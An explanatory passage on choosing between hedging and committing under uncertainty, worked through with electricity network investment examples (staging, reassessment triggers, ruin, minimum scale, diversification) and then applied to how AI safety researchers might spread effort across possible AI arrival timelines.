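The ranking also depends on the 50% probability given to high demand. Staging the network is worth its extra cost only if that probability is below about 64%. In the original four-future example, high demand has a 69% chance if capital costs are low. At that probability the full network is worth $8.3m and the staged one $7.6m, so the company should build the whole line at once. Equal weights on high and low demand therefore make flexibility look more valuable than the regulator's earlier figures do.

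Waiting to decide on the second round of investment saved fairly little on the British grid. A planner who had to fix both rounds in 2010 would have spent £27m more on average than one who could decide the second round in 2020. New lines take about ten years to build, and most of the useful ones were worth building in nearly every scenario, so the planner usually had nothing left to decide in 2020.

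Australian companies can also reconsider before they start building. The AER's guidelines describe triggers for reopening an assessment, such as a 10% rise in the preferred option's cost or a 5% change in forecast demand over ten years. Another possible trigger is a cost increase equal to half the preferred option's lead over the runner-up. In the four-future example, generation leads by $0.3m, so a rise of $0.15m, or about half a per cent of its cost, would be enough. This trigger would probably go off all the time, but its sensitivity is a fair sign of how little separates the two plans.

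### Losses the company can't survive

Expected value counts a $20m loss as twice as bad as a $10m loss, which is wrong if the larger loss would close the company. Suppose the net values in the four-future example were the company's own profits, and any loss above $10m would bankrupt it. The network option would then have a 45% chance of bankrupting it, generation a 25% chance, and the demand-side option no chance. If bankruptcy caused a further $1.2m of damage, generation's $0.3m lead would disappear.

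Ruin matters even more when decisions repeat. An investor might repeatedly put all her money into a project that triples it half the time and loses all of it the other half. Each round has an expected return of 50%, so after ten rounds her expected wealth is about 58 times what she started with. But she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. She should keep some money back each time, even though that lowers her expected wealth.

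A hedge protects the company from ruin only if it covers every ruinous future, which generation doesn't do here.

### When commitment is better

Spreading money across possible futures works badly when projects have a minimum useful size. Half a power line, for example, carries no electricity. A company that splits $30m equally among three projects that each need $30m could end up with nothing, whichever future occurs.

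To see how scale changes the result more generally, suppose that spending a whole budget on one future pays $100m if that future arrives and nothing otherwise. With the regulator's probabilities, the four focused plans have expected payoffs of $10m, $25m, $45m and $20m. An equal split puts a quarter of the budget into each future, so only one quarter pays off, and the amount depends on how the payoff grows with spending.

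| Payoff grows with | Payoff from an equal split | Focused plans it beats |
|---|---|---|
| the square of the money | $6.25m | none |
| the money | $25m | those for the 10% and 20% futures |
| the square root of the money | $50m | all four |

In the first row, an equal split does worse than every focused plan, even a bet on the future with only a 10% chance. If the payoff grows with the money raised to the power a, this happens whenever (1/K)ᵃ is below the smallest probability. The gambler who split her money equally could count on 1/K of the best bet's return only because her winnings were proportional to her stake.

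In the last row, the first dollars spent on each future do the most good, so it makes sense to spread the budget. But the company would do better than an equal split by putting 64% of the budget into the 45% future, 20% into the 25% future, 13% into the 20% future and 3% into the 10% future, for an expected payoff of $56m.

The company also has more reason to commit if it can reverse the decision cheaply. Suppose it could abandon the network option once it knew which future had occurred, and recover part of the $26.9m cost. When capital costs are high and demand is low, the line is worth only $5m, so the company would abandon it if it could recover more than that. If it could recover $11.8m, the network option's expected value would rise to $1.1m, the same as generation's. If it could recover more, it should build the network option despite the 45% probability. A power line probably has little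 resale value, but a company that leases equipment or runs a pilot scheme may be able to get out cheaply.

A company that makes many independent investments has less need to protect itself on each one. A single generation project like the regulator's has a 55% chance of losing money. A company with 100 independent projects of this kind would expect to make $110m in total, with only about a 15% chance of an overall loss. It could choose the plan with the highest expected value each time and ignore the risk of any single project. That still wouldn't justify the network option at 45%, since 100 of those would lose about $60m on average. Projects on one grid, however, are not independent, because weak demand would hurt all of them at once.

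### Spreading effort across AI timelines

People who want the arrival of powerful AI to go well have the same choice between hedging and committing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for hedging in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He estimates when AI will both be able to take over the world if its goals are wrong and have doubled the pace of science and technology. His median year is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

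Even people known for expecting advanced AI early give a wide range of dates for its arrival. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to match top human experts at nearly every mental task. His forecast implies a 28% chance that this happens during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if arrival during the next term were certain because it is the most likely. Nobody would then prepare for an earlier arrival or use the extra time that a later one would allow.

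Ord wants governments and academics to give the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book can have large effects if AI arrives late. A book takes about five years to make a difference, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five.

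One reply is that people should consider how much their effort could achieve in each period, as well as the probabilities. The organisation Forethought makes this point in a rough research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). On Kokotajlo's figures, effort aimed at the current term would need to achieve only 1.25 times as much as effort aimed at the next one to be the better choice. Some argue that effort aimed at an early arrival achieves more, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. Forethought accepts that both points are important but thinks the argument leaves out major considerations on the other side.

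Another reply is that only work for a late arrival can wait. This option-value argument is strong for tasks that people could do just as well in 2032. It is much weaker for building a research field or a career in government, which takes many years however much money people spend at the end.

Thousands of people can hedge across different periods while each commits to one, provided that somebody checks which periods are getting too little attention. Someone who instead spends a quarter of a career on each of four periods may never become good enough at anything to make a difference.
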